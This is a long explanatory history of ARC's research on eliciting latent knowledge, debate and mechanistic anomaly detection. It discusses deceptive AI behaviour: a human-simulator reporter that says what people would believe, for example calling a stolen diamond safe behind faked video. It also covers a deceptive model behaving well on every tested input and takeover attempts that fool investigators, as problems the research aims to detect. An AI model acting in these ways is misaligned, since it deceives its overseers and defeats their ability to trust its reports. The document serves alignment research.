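They propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can train the reporter on cases that people understand. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They would then hope the reporter keeps answering truthfully when a stronger AI does something people can't detect.

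To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Anyone who knows some of the values can use the net to calculate the probabilities of the others. The two nets may have very different variables. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

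At least two reporters would then do equally well in training:

- **Direct translator:** It finds the points in the predictor's net that contain the diamond, and reports which of the person's locations they fall in.
- **Human simulator:** It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

As long as people judge every training example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. If a thief later takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Nothing in the training data favors the direct translator. If people mislabel some examples, the data favor the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

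### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues presented the worst-case method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker describes a world in which that training might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest one that training might produce instead. The builder can win by showing that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would find the honest reporter. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

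The breaker has to describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer but gives a plainly wrong one. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair example, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether that is theft. This rule let the researchers make progress without a formal definition of knowledge.

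After the breaker succeeds with the human simulator, the builder proposes that a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the examples. Suppose people could discover 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The trusted person exploits number 9, and an observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some training examples wrong, while the direct translator gets them right.

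The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses and reasons as well as possible using the concepts people have, so it passes this training too. But it would miss an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as a transistor effect that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

### Amplification and debate at their best

The builder's next idea is to teach people the missing physics, with help from AI assistants trained by amplification, debate or a similar method. The assistants could suggest hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues used "doing science" to mean all the normal ways people improve their understanding, including reading a book or thinking through an argument. They acknowledged that there might be no safe way to train such assistants, but assumed for the sake of argument that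 amplification and debate work as hoped, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly.

The breaker can still answer that science and gradient descent improve knowledge in different ways. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Science improves people's beliefs through changes they understand. There is no obvious reason why the two processes should learn the same things with the same amount of computation, and gradient descent may need much less for some kinds of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts how proteins fold. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

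The difference in cost matters because the solution has to be competitive. Suppose training the predictor costs $100 million, while assistants who could teach people everything it knows would cost $1 billion. Developers who can spend only slightly more than their rivals will be able to teach people only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter that reasons perfectly within that partial understanding will pass every test the people and their assistants can devise, but it will miss any attack that depends on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

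Christiano and colleagues claimed only that such a gap is plausible, and did not measure these costs. They noted that a builder could win by showing that assisted people can learn anything gradient descent can learn. The argument also depends on how strict the budget is. A developer who could afford to spend ten times as much would avoid the problem in the $1 billion example, but Christiano had told Yudkowsky in 2018 that even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much.

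The argument does not rule out a useful role for debate. Christiano and colleagues thought that optimists about alignment were implicitly hoping either that honest reporting would be easy to train, or that developers could supervise weaker AI systems with methods such as debate and then use those systems to help find a more lasting solution.

### A better model without a diamond

If gradient descent is so good at learning about the world, people could try using imitative generalization to adopt what it learns. With the same budget as the predictor, this method might find a Bayes net that people could never have found through science. The builder hopes the new net will add facts about transistors and keep the familiar variables for diamonds and robbers.

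In the breaker's story, the best net has no such variables. Christiano and colleagues called this ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. People who adopt the new net can use it to predict the video but not to say where the diamond is.

The simplest example of a mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones is a net that describes the world only in terms of atoms, although they did not think this very likely. A model might also make long-term predictions about society from unfamiliar principles, without ever representing what individual people believe or want. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which the model's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human ones and people can't easily describe them. They pointed out that researchers could recognize some of the computations inside large language models,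 but that there were many others they could not recognize.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this settled the question. They imagined aliens handing people the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but perhaps only a few years to work out how it corresponds to everyday life, because the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. They wanted to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model, but could not yet do so.

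### Why fixing obfuscated arguments would leave ELK open

If the rules of debate always separated obfuscated arguments from sound ones, judges could trust every sound argument that the debaters produced. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* already assumes that debate works this well. Its counterexample concerns knowledge for which the debaters may be unable to produce any argument that people can follow, at least within a competitive budget. In a comment on a newer form of debate, Barnes later wrote that separating the two kinds of argument would let people trust more of them but would not fully solve ELK, because models might still know things for which they have no argument that people can understand.

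A solution to ELK could make it unnecessary to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. An honest reporter could not locate the flaw, since neither debater knows where it is, but it would report that the conclusion is false, which both debaters know.

Alex Ray, an AI researcher, asked why debate would not solve the SmartVault case. He imagined two AI barristers, one arguing for approving a plan and the other for rejecting it. If the plan would put a screen in front of the camera, the second barrister has an incentive to mention the screen, and anyone can understand what a screen is. Ray knew about obfuscated arguments, but he thought a judge could disbelieve any argument too obscure to follow. Since Christiano had helped write the original debate paper, Ray assumed he was missing something.

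He was told that the fact is simple but the evidence for it may not be. The predictor's Bayes net may work "just because". To prove that there is a screen, the barrister would have to argue that the net is a good explanation of reality and that it implies a screen. The judge needs only a small piece of a huge computation, but there may be no short proof that a given piece is the right one, and different pieces can lead to different verdicts. It would not help for the judge to disbelieve whatever is too obscure, because the judge would then reject true warnings along with false ones.

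Ray had thought of ELK as a way to choose which pieces to show the judge. The reply was that in ELK the person asks for a piece, and the model has to report what the piece contains instead of making something up. Ray accepted this.

The two problems are less alike than the reply suggested by describing the missing information as obfuscated knowledge. In the OpenAI physics debates, a bad argument contained a false step that the judge could have checked if anyone had been able to identify it. There may be no such step in the SmartVault, because the argument that the screen exists may be no shorter than the network itself.

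### Penalizing the human simulator

Labels alone could not distinguish the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how they work. Training can minimize the sum of a reporter's errors and a penalty for some undesirable feature. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favor the direct translator | The breaker's answer |
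|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs to define human concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex than simulating a person |
| Computation time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap if the training cases are not very hard |
| Use of the predictor's later steps | It can report a theft before the predictor has worked out the whole video | What people will believe may be clear before what will happen is |
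| Working with many different predictors | It fits the concepts of one particular predictor | The simulator can memorize its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between cases | It describes one world, while the simulator judges each case separately | The simulator can learn to look consistent to the people checking |

The answer about later steps relies on a careful thief, who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point the predictor hasn't computed whether the theft will happen, but people are already certain not to detect one. If the reporter saves time by stopping as soon as it can predict what people will believe, it will answer that the diamond is safe.

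None of these penalties worked in the worst case, but some came closer than others. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training cases would be hard enough to make the direct translator need less computation than the human simulator. They also considered their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favored the direct translator. By the end, they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

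The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited other people to play the builder, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them.

### What counts as a plausible story

Rohin Shah liked the worst-case method but could not tell which failure stories it allowed. He worried that, whatever the algorithm, developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a model learns or how these will work in new circumstances. He turned this worry into a general failure story in which the designers overlook some circumstance C, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then C happens. Even an amplified designer can't think of everything, so this story seems to defeat any proposal.

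Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't, but that Shah's version was only a starting point. He would go on to ask what the model had learned, why training would select it over a model that did even better, and why its rule would lead it to kill people in circumstance C. Sometimes the answers contradict one another and he drops the story. But he can't specify a billion parameters, so he accepts a story as plausible if it survives a limited number of these questions. Shah answered that this took judgment he could not reproduce, which he said was more a comment on his own abilities than on the method.

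Another commenter offered a story against every scheme that uses AI helpers. Perhaps no model is both capable enough to help with alignment and simple enough for people to trust without help from other models. Evolution seems not to have produced a creature that meets both conditions between the first mammal, which was too simple to help, and humans, who are too complex to trust in this way. If a story this general counts, the method rules out amplification and debate without anyone examining how they work. Christiano guards against this by asking for detail, but the verdict then depends on when the person applying the method stops asking. *Eliciting latent knowledge* reduces this problem with rules for what the breaker's counterexample has to show, though plausibility is still a matter of judgment.

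### The record of security proofs

Christiano compared his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at precise definitions. Wei Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai, and cited practical systems that had failed despite security proofs. An alignment argument could fail in the same way if its definitions or assumptions were wrong.

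Christiano thought that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that the people who build systems don't care enough to prevent them. He suggested testing this on SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote computers, and guessed that experts already knew of a material weakness in its security proof or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort. He also doubted how far the comparison between security and alignment held, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary than about withstanding one. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

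If Christiano was right about SSH, a determined search would find most gaps in an alignment argument before anyone relied on it. But that was a guess from a quick look at one paper, and his method has a similar weakness. When nobody can find a failure story, how reliable that result is depends on how well people searched. Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would also want proofs of key properties where possible, tests on inputs designed to cause failure, and training runs made deliberately worse to see whether the safety argument still held.

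### Toy models

Real neural networks do not reason with one tidy Bayes net or simulate a room atom by atom, so some readers doubted that anyone could learn much about them from such stories. Christiano agreed that real models would be messier, but expected parts of their reasoning to resemble these simple forms. He had not seen an alignment technique that worked because a model was complicated, so he was skeptical that a technique that failed in a simple case would succeed in a messy one.

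One commenter had the opposite worry, that a technique might work in toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano agreed this was more likely. He planned to start with simple cases before moving to complicated ones, and suspected that an algorithm that worked in all the simple cases would have roughly the right form.

*ELK shaving* criticizes the problem as an "incredibly narrow slice" of the subject. Its title plays on "yak shaving", slang for an endless series of small tasks that have to be done before the real one. A reader replied that the diagrams were only meant to make the idea concrete, and that ELK was largely an attempt to overcome the limits of amplification and debate. The reply is fair, since the argument that gradient descent can outpace science requires only that a model's useful knowledge can exceed what people could learn with help and similar resources, not that there be a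 vault or a Bayes net.

The toy cases are less useful for predicting when a technique will fail. Christiano and colleagues accepted that the messiness of realistic models might change the point of failure. In their example, a technique that fails once a predictor's Bayes net has 10⁹ parameters might keep working on a realistic model until it has 10¹², because most of the realistic model's parameters would not belong to a single net. A developer deciding whether to train a particular model with debate needs to know where that limit lies and can't learn it from a worst-case story.

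## Whether critics or the researchers' own work changed the program

In 2016, Christiano was developing amplification. By the end of 2021, he was working on a problem that he thought would remain even if amplification worked. There are three possible explanations for the change, and they make different predictions:

- Outside objections changed the plan. Christiano's views should then have shifted soon after critics spoke up, and his later work should deal with the problems they described.
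- The team's own findings changed it. The shift should then follow the debate experiments of 2019, and the new method should deal with what went wrong in them.
- Christiano returned to theory for other reasons, such as wanting a different kind of work. His opinion of amplification then need not have changed around the time he moved.

More than one of these explanations can be true, because the content of Christiano's ideas, his decision to look beyond amplification, and the date he took up theory full-time may each have a different cause. Critics can supply an idea without changing anyone's plans, and a researcher can choose a new direction years before having time to pursue it.

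### The order of events

The last column of the table separates dates that come from texts of the time from dates that Christiano later gave from memory.

| Date | Event | Kind | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | Christiano discusses the translation example at a workshop | Objection | Memory |
| 2016 | Christiano moves from theory toward applied work | Change of direction | Memory |
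| Mid-2017 | Christiano stops expecting amplification to work without many big changes | Change of view | Memory |
| Early 2018 | Christiano thinks amplification needs fundamental new ingredients | Change of view | Memory |
| February 2018 | Christiano describes ways to train for the worst case | Own work | Text |
| Spring 2018 | Yudkowsky, Armstrong, Dai and others publish objections | Objection | Text |
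| 2019 | Christiano describes computations that a tree may be unable to match | Own finding | Text |
| Late 2019 | The debate team meets an argument whose flaw the honest side can't locate | Own finding | Text |
| Mid-2020 | Christiano writes about inaccessible information and, a month later, proposes learning the prior | Finding and change of direction | Text |
| December 2020 | The debate team reports obfuscated arguments and stops revising its rules | Finding and change of direction | Text |
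| About the end of 2020 | Christiano stops spending most of his time writing code | Change of direction | Memory |
| March 2021 | Christiano explains the worst-case method and a failure of imitative generalization | Own finding | Text |
| April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC | Change of direction | Text |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes its report on ELK | Change of direction | Text |

Judging by the published texts alone, the team's own findings seem to have been decisive in changing the program. The debate team got stuck in late 2019, Christiano proposed a different method some months later, and he gave up applied work around the end of that year. But dates recalled from memory put his change of mind in 2017 and early 2018, before the debate experiments and most of the public criticism.

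### Christiano's answer to Shah

Most of those dates come from Christiano's reply to Shah, who had asked in the comments on *My research methodology* why Christiano had started work on a different algorithm. Christiano first corrected the premise, saying that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going and was now returning to it for a variety of reasons, which he did not list. He said his story was "definitely not" that he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready.

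He doubted there had ever been a time when he couldn't describe a way amplification might fail. His optimism may have peaked while he was writing his 2016 post on ALBA, and by the time he finished it he had thought of such a failure. Over the years, he raised his estimate of how much he would have to add to amplification. Until mid-2017, he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, though he called this a bit of a simplification. By early 2018, he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. He saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it, so the date he moved on from amplification depends partly on definition.

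The translation example seems to have changed Christiano's ideas well before it changed his plans. Around 2016, he began to think of amplification as at best providing an "enlightened prior", a well-considered set of starting beliefs to update as evidence comes in. Learning the prior, which he published in 2020, also starts from people's judgments of what is plausible. Christiano did not draw this connection in his reply, but the similarity suggests that the method grew partly out of his response to a 2016 objection.

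He gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was his move to applied work, which he said was much of the reason his views stopped changing so rapidly. He knew plenty of people who thought it was unreasonable both to make that move in 2016 and to reverse it in 2021. The second was that he had not worked out what safety in the worst case required. He had a vague idea of informed oversight, but he didn't know which parts were hard or necessary, and he had to work through many examples before he felt confident.

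Christiano gave the debate experiments only a small role in this history. He said that the problem in Barnes's report should have been obvious in advance, but that too many things might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved. On this account, the experiments drew attention to a weakness he could have found by reasoning.

### How reliable the account is

Some texts from the time support Christiano's recollection. When he announced his prize in March 2018, shortly before Yudkowsky wrote his critique, his list of obstacles already included kinds of thinking that might be impossible to split up safely. His 2019 post on universality included the simulated room and the opaque stock-market program, so even before the debate team got stuck, he was worried about knowledge that a tree can't reach.

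Christiano wrote in his 2020 post on inaccessible information that it did not reflect growing pessimism about amplification, yet only a month later he proposed learning the prior. This seemed inconsistent to Dai, who asked whether Christiano had been counting the new method as a form of amplification. Christiano replied that the post covered the same kinds of hard cases as his work of a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant it more to clarify his views than to announce a change in them. He had told Shah that his recent posts were largely an attempt to catch up in public with what he already thought. If so, the order in which he published his ideas is a poor guide to what influenced them.

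The early 2018 date is harder to check, because Christiano gave it from memory three years later and the discussions he mentioned were private conversations at OpenAI. Hindsight may also have affected his account. He wrote that what safety required now felt "super obvious" to him but had been "pretty murky" at the time, and people can easily come to believe they accepted a familiar argument earlier than they did.

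Even if the date is right, it does not rule out the critics' influence. "Early 2018" could include March, when Yudkowsky wrote his critique, and that critique grew out of earlier conversations with Christiano. Discussions with MIRI researchers had also made Christiano more pessimistic about one of his proposals, and published criticism alone would not show the effect of such conversations.

### What the team said about the change

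At the time, Barnes and Christiano connected the debate results to a new research direction. Their hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning in steps and by generalizing from data. Debate was meant to check the first kind of knowledge, but obfuscated arguments showed that it might fail even there. For the second kind, they wrote that they had been thinking about approaches such as learning the prior. They expected machine learning experiments or theory to be more useful for this than more experiments with people.

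In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team had sorted problems into those it could fix by adjusting the rules and those that called for "a completely different approach". Obfuscated arguments were in the second group, and Barnes said Christiano's idea for dealing with that group was imitative generalization. By then Barnes had stopped working on debate.

This is good evidence that the team's findings ended its experiments on the rules of debate, but weaker evidence that they led to the next method, imitative generalization. Christiano told Shah that this method simplified and improved on a kind of algorithm he had been considering for some time. Barnes also described it as something to combine with amplification or debate, and thought it plausible that together they would cover every way of knowing things. So in the spring of 2021, the team still saw the original methods as part of the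 answer.

Christiano gave a different reason for the new direction in a December 2021 interview with Filan. He said that breaking a question into smaller ones will not reveal the height of the Eiffel Tower, because someone has to go and look. A trained model may know the height without being able to look it up. For this reason, he by then usually thought of combining task-splitting with imitative generalization. This reasoning would hold even if debaters could find every flaw in each other's arguments.

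The report on ELK, by Christiano and colleagues, contains the most direct statement about where ARC's research came from. It says ARC was focusing on the issues in the report because Christiano had spent time exploring possible obstacles to debate and amplification. He thought the most severe difficulties would arise even if both methods worked as well as anyone could hope. A footnote gives nine examples of the thinking behind this, including his posts on ALBA, informed oversight and security amplification, the original papers on debate and amplification, and the report on obfuscated arguments. All nine come from Christiano and people he worked with, and the footnote doesn't include the critiques by Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Dai.

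This is consistent with what Christiano told Shah. The report explains why ARC chose its problem, and his denial was about why he returned to theory. He could have returned for unrelated reasons and then picked the problem that seemed most important to him.

The footnote is also weak evidence of who influenced whom, because it points readers to earlier work without tracing where each idea came from. Elsewhere in the same report, Christiano and colleagues credit other researchers with raising similar problems over the previous ten years. They describe their method as related to one that Yudkowsky set out in 2015, though they were more willing to consider strange counterexamples and did not claim that their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI. They also say that Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my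 finger".

Even if an outsider had an idea first, Christiano may have reached it independently rather than been persuaded by that person. In *My research methodology*, he described much of his progress over ten years as rediscovering things that other people already knew.

### Who counts as an outsider

The distinction between critics and researchers is blurry. Dai never belonged to the team but had followed Christiano's work for years. Saunders, who won a prize for criticism in 2018, later built the web interface the team used for its debates. Hubinger commented on drafts of the December 2020 report. Mark Xu took part in many of the debates and a year later co-wrote the report on ELK.

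Irving is the hardest to classify because he helped invent debate and was also one of its early critics. Barnes and Christiano credited him and others with anticipating obfuscated arguments and linked to an online document, but a reader reported that it was private, so the public can't tell how clearly he and the others had stated the problem. If the objection came from inside the team, the experiments partly confirmed a concern its members already had.

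### Ideas, direction and timing

Critics most clearly influenced the content of Christiano's ideas. The translation example described a kind of knowledge that amplification has trouble reaching, and he was still working on a more general form of that problem in 2021. The most prominent objections of 2018 had less effect on what he worked on next. Yudkowsky and Armstrong had doubted that amplification would stay trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues assumed in the ELK report, for the sake of argument, that it would, so ELK was not an attempt to answer either critic.

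The decision to look beyond amplification seems to have come mainly from Christiano's own work on hard cases. His 2019 post is the best evidence, because it came before the debate team's discovery and does not depend on his memory. The team's results then added another reason for the change he was already considering, by making it less attractive to keep improving the existing methods.

The timing depended more on what kind of work Christiano was doing. He published a method designed for the kind of knowledge in the translation example about four years after he heard the example, and he spent much of that time on applied work. In 2021, when he was working on theory full-time, the report on ELK came only nine months after his account of how imitative generalization could fail. He had told Shah that he might eventually have described yet another algorithm if he had stayed in applied work, but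 that this would probably happen much sooner now that he was focusing on theory.

Christiano's return to theory did not necessarily reflect a low opinion of applied work. Christiano, who had a doctorate in learning theory, told Filan that staring at whiteboards was a big change after years of mostly writing code. He said that when he did theoretical work, it was not always because he thought theory was the most valuable thing anyone could do. He also thought he would know by the end of 2022 whether the work was getting anywhere, and could wind it down if it wasn't. He said he went back for several reasons but never listed them, so a loss of faith in the existing algorithms could still have been one.

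### Irving and the worst case

Irving knew about the same problems and kept working on debate. He was the colleague Christiano mostly talked to about the missing ingredients from early 2018, and he commented on drafts of the report on obfuscated arguments. Christiano told Shah that Irving had never been as worried about these issues as he was. He thought this was partly because he focused on the worst case, while Irving had the more typical aim of finding something good enough to work in practice.

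Irving's later work fits this description fairly well. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (July 2022), he and Filan discussed three projects intended to make debate between language models practical. One had language models look for flaws in language models, another had them support their claims with citations, and the third estimated how uncertain they should be about the quality of an answer. Three years later, he co-authored *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* at the UK's AI Security Institute. It lists the things that debate still needs, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, the problem that had led Barnes and Christiano to stop revising the rules. The institute's new alignment team turned the remaining gaps into a research agenda.

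One plausible story of how a method could fail was enough reason for Christiano to look elsewhere, and the 2020 report gave him one. Someone who wants a method that works in practice also needs to know how often the failure occurs and whether a better version would avoid it. The report's results, which included no success rates, were not enough to settle either question, so Irving still had good reason to continue.

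The comparison is limited because it involves only two people, and one of them supplied the explanation of how they differed. If Irving was less worried, he may have judged the problems less serious as well as applied a different standard. Barnes also suggested that Irving was perhaps more inclined to expect developers to train AI systems with debate itself. Barnes and Christiano mostly saw debate as an easier way to study amplification, so they had less reason to keep repairing it.

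Christiano's contrast may also make Irving sound more relaxed than he was, at least in later years. Irving was chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization he had co-founded, when Reed (2026) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He told Reed he saw no strong argument that a model that cheats in small ways would behave well once it could carry out a large harmful plan. He wanted training procedures strong enough to supervise the abilities of the models they produce. So someone can worry about the same dangers as Christiano and still think debate is worth repairing.

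The objections alone are therefore unlikely to explain Christiano's turn. Because he focused on the worst case, they counted more heavily against amplification and debate for him than for Irving. He also had that focus before the findings that seem to have led to it. He was already writing about worst-case training in February 2018, and that spring he asked for criticism based on very pessimistic assumptions. His 2021 writing was mainly a fuller account of a standard he had been applying for years. But the standard does not explain the timing either, because by his own account he spent nearly three more years mostly writing code after deciding that amplification needed something new.

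## From eliciting knowledge to estimating model behavior at ARC

After its report on ELK, ARC looked for a way to notice deception without first getting a model to answer questions honestly. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano returned to the example of the diamond in the vault. Developers collect many cases in which a model predicts video of a safe diamond and they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. They then look for an explanation of why the model makes that prediction. In these cases, the explanation depends on the diamond staying where it is. When the model later predicts a safe diamond again, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction. If a thief has faked the video, the model predicts a safe diamond for a different reason, and developers can flag the case as an anomaly without knowing what that reason is.

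### Heuristic arguments

Anomaly detection needs a mathematical account of what an explanation is. Proofs about a large neural network would be too hard to find, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from its structure without proving the estimate correct. ARC's 2022 paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence" set out this problem. The title refers to treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mark Xu told Filan in July 2023 that ARC hoped a formal theory of such arguments would allow it to define an anomaly mathematically.

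The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², or 1 in 191 near one million. The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians generally find this argument convincing, although it is not a proof. Anyone can improve the argument by pointing out a connection between n and n + 2. For example, if n is odd then so is n + 2, which makes twin primes more common than in the first estimate.

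ARC bases its agenda on the belief that every surprising pattern has an explanation of this kind, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. If this is true of neural networks, an algorithm should be able to use a good enough explanation to calculate how a network behaves.

### Training against an estimate

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, described the current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which was online by June 2026. He was giving his own view, not ARC's official one. The plan has four steps:

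1. Monitor a model's training and record structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator, an algorithm that calculates a model's behavior from its weights.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make that probability acceptably small.

Ordinary testing can't do this, because a rare failure may never appear in the tests. *Competing with sampling*, which ARC published in 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability by running random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ of them, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's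 probability separately, using about three million inputs in total.

The explanation is for the algorithm, not for people, and it may be as large as the model and just as hard to read. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it does. Finished weights might be just as opaque. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, because recording the structure as it forms would avoid having to unscramble the weights afterward.

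### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the matching sampling principle as a standard for judging its estimators. The principle is that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling that takes about the same computing time.

In the formal version, a network M with parameters θ receives a context c and an input x, both random. The estimator G also receives an explanation π, whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. It may run for about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

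𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs. Without the random context, the explanation would only have to work for one question, so it could simply contain the answer.

A stronger version of the principle requires an algorithm that finds the explanation alongside training, in time proportional to the training time, because an explanation is of no use if nobody can find it. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano considered almost hopeless in 2018.

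ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose the initial estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. The new estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, not 1, unless the explanation gives a reason why the network would behave the same way on other inputs. The rule is strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every tested input.

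### Counting prime factors

Winer illustrated the difference by asking how many of the integers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). If λ(n) is +1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the task is to estimate the average of λ over these integers.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the integers and finds 480 even cases and 520 odd ones, for a total of −40. The sampling estimate is −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimator instead assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are uncorrelated. The unchecked values should then add up to about zero, so the estimate is −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. If the assumptions are good, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, whereas a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. If the assumptions are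 bad, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate, but ARC claims that there would then be a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

Winer wrote that mathematicians could prove the first assumption, and that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

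The proof settles the second assumption only in a limited sense. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the running total of λ: for any δ > 0, the sum of the first N values is smaller in size than N^(1/2+δ) once N is large enough. Since every λ(n)² is 1,

(λ(1) + … + λ(N))² = N + Σ λ(i)λ(j)

where the last sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j. A bound on the total therefore limits that sum too, and the average product of two different values shrinks almost as fast as 1/N. The values are uncorrelated on average over all pairs, which is what the estimate of zero needs. They are not independent, however. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) is always −λ(n). An average over all pairs also doesn't settle whether neighbors such as λ(n) and λ(n + 1) are related, because neighbors make up a tiny share of the pairs.

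### Results so far

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), its researchers estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random weights without running them. Their algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling. The researchers compared this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to account for how training changes the network, which they expected to be much harder.

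Christiano said in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He said that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny models, would be a huge milestone.

Experiments on language models have given mixed results. ARC's first empirical paper, summarized in *Low probability estimation in language models* (2024), compared ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare word. Deliberately sampling inputs likely to produce the word worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, a method closer to ARC's ideas. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI tested many anomaly detectors on models trained to behave oddly in certain situations. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all.

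### What the plan still lacks

ARC's work on anomaly detection is now mostly on hold. Winer wrote that the idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He could not begin to say how it would work, and did not think his colleagues could either.

That leaves a gap in the case that started this research. Christiano suggested asking an estimator how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimated probability should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. He acknowledged this exception, which is the same problem as the fake video in the vault. To deal with it, ARC would need to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

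The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda. He favored an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgment. But training would then have to distinguish improving the world from persuading the user that it had improved.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plan. With ARC's support, he explained why in a series of posts that began with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another paving the road in New York. He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about 0%, and believed his former colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%.

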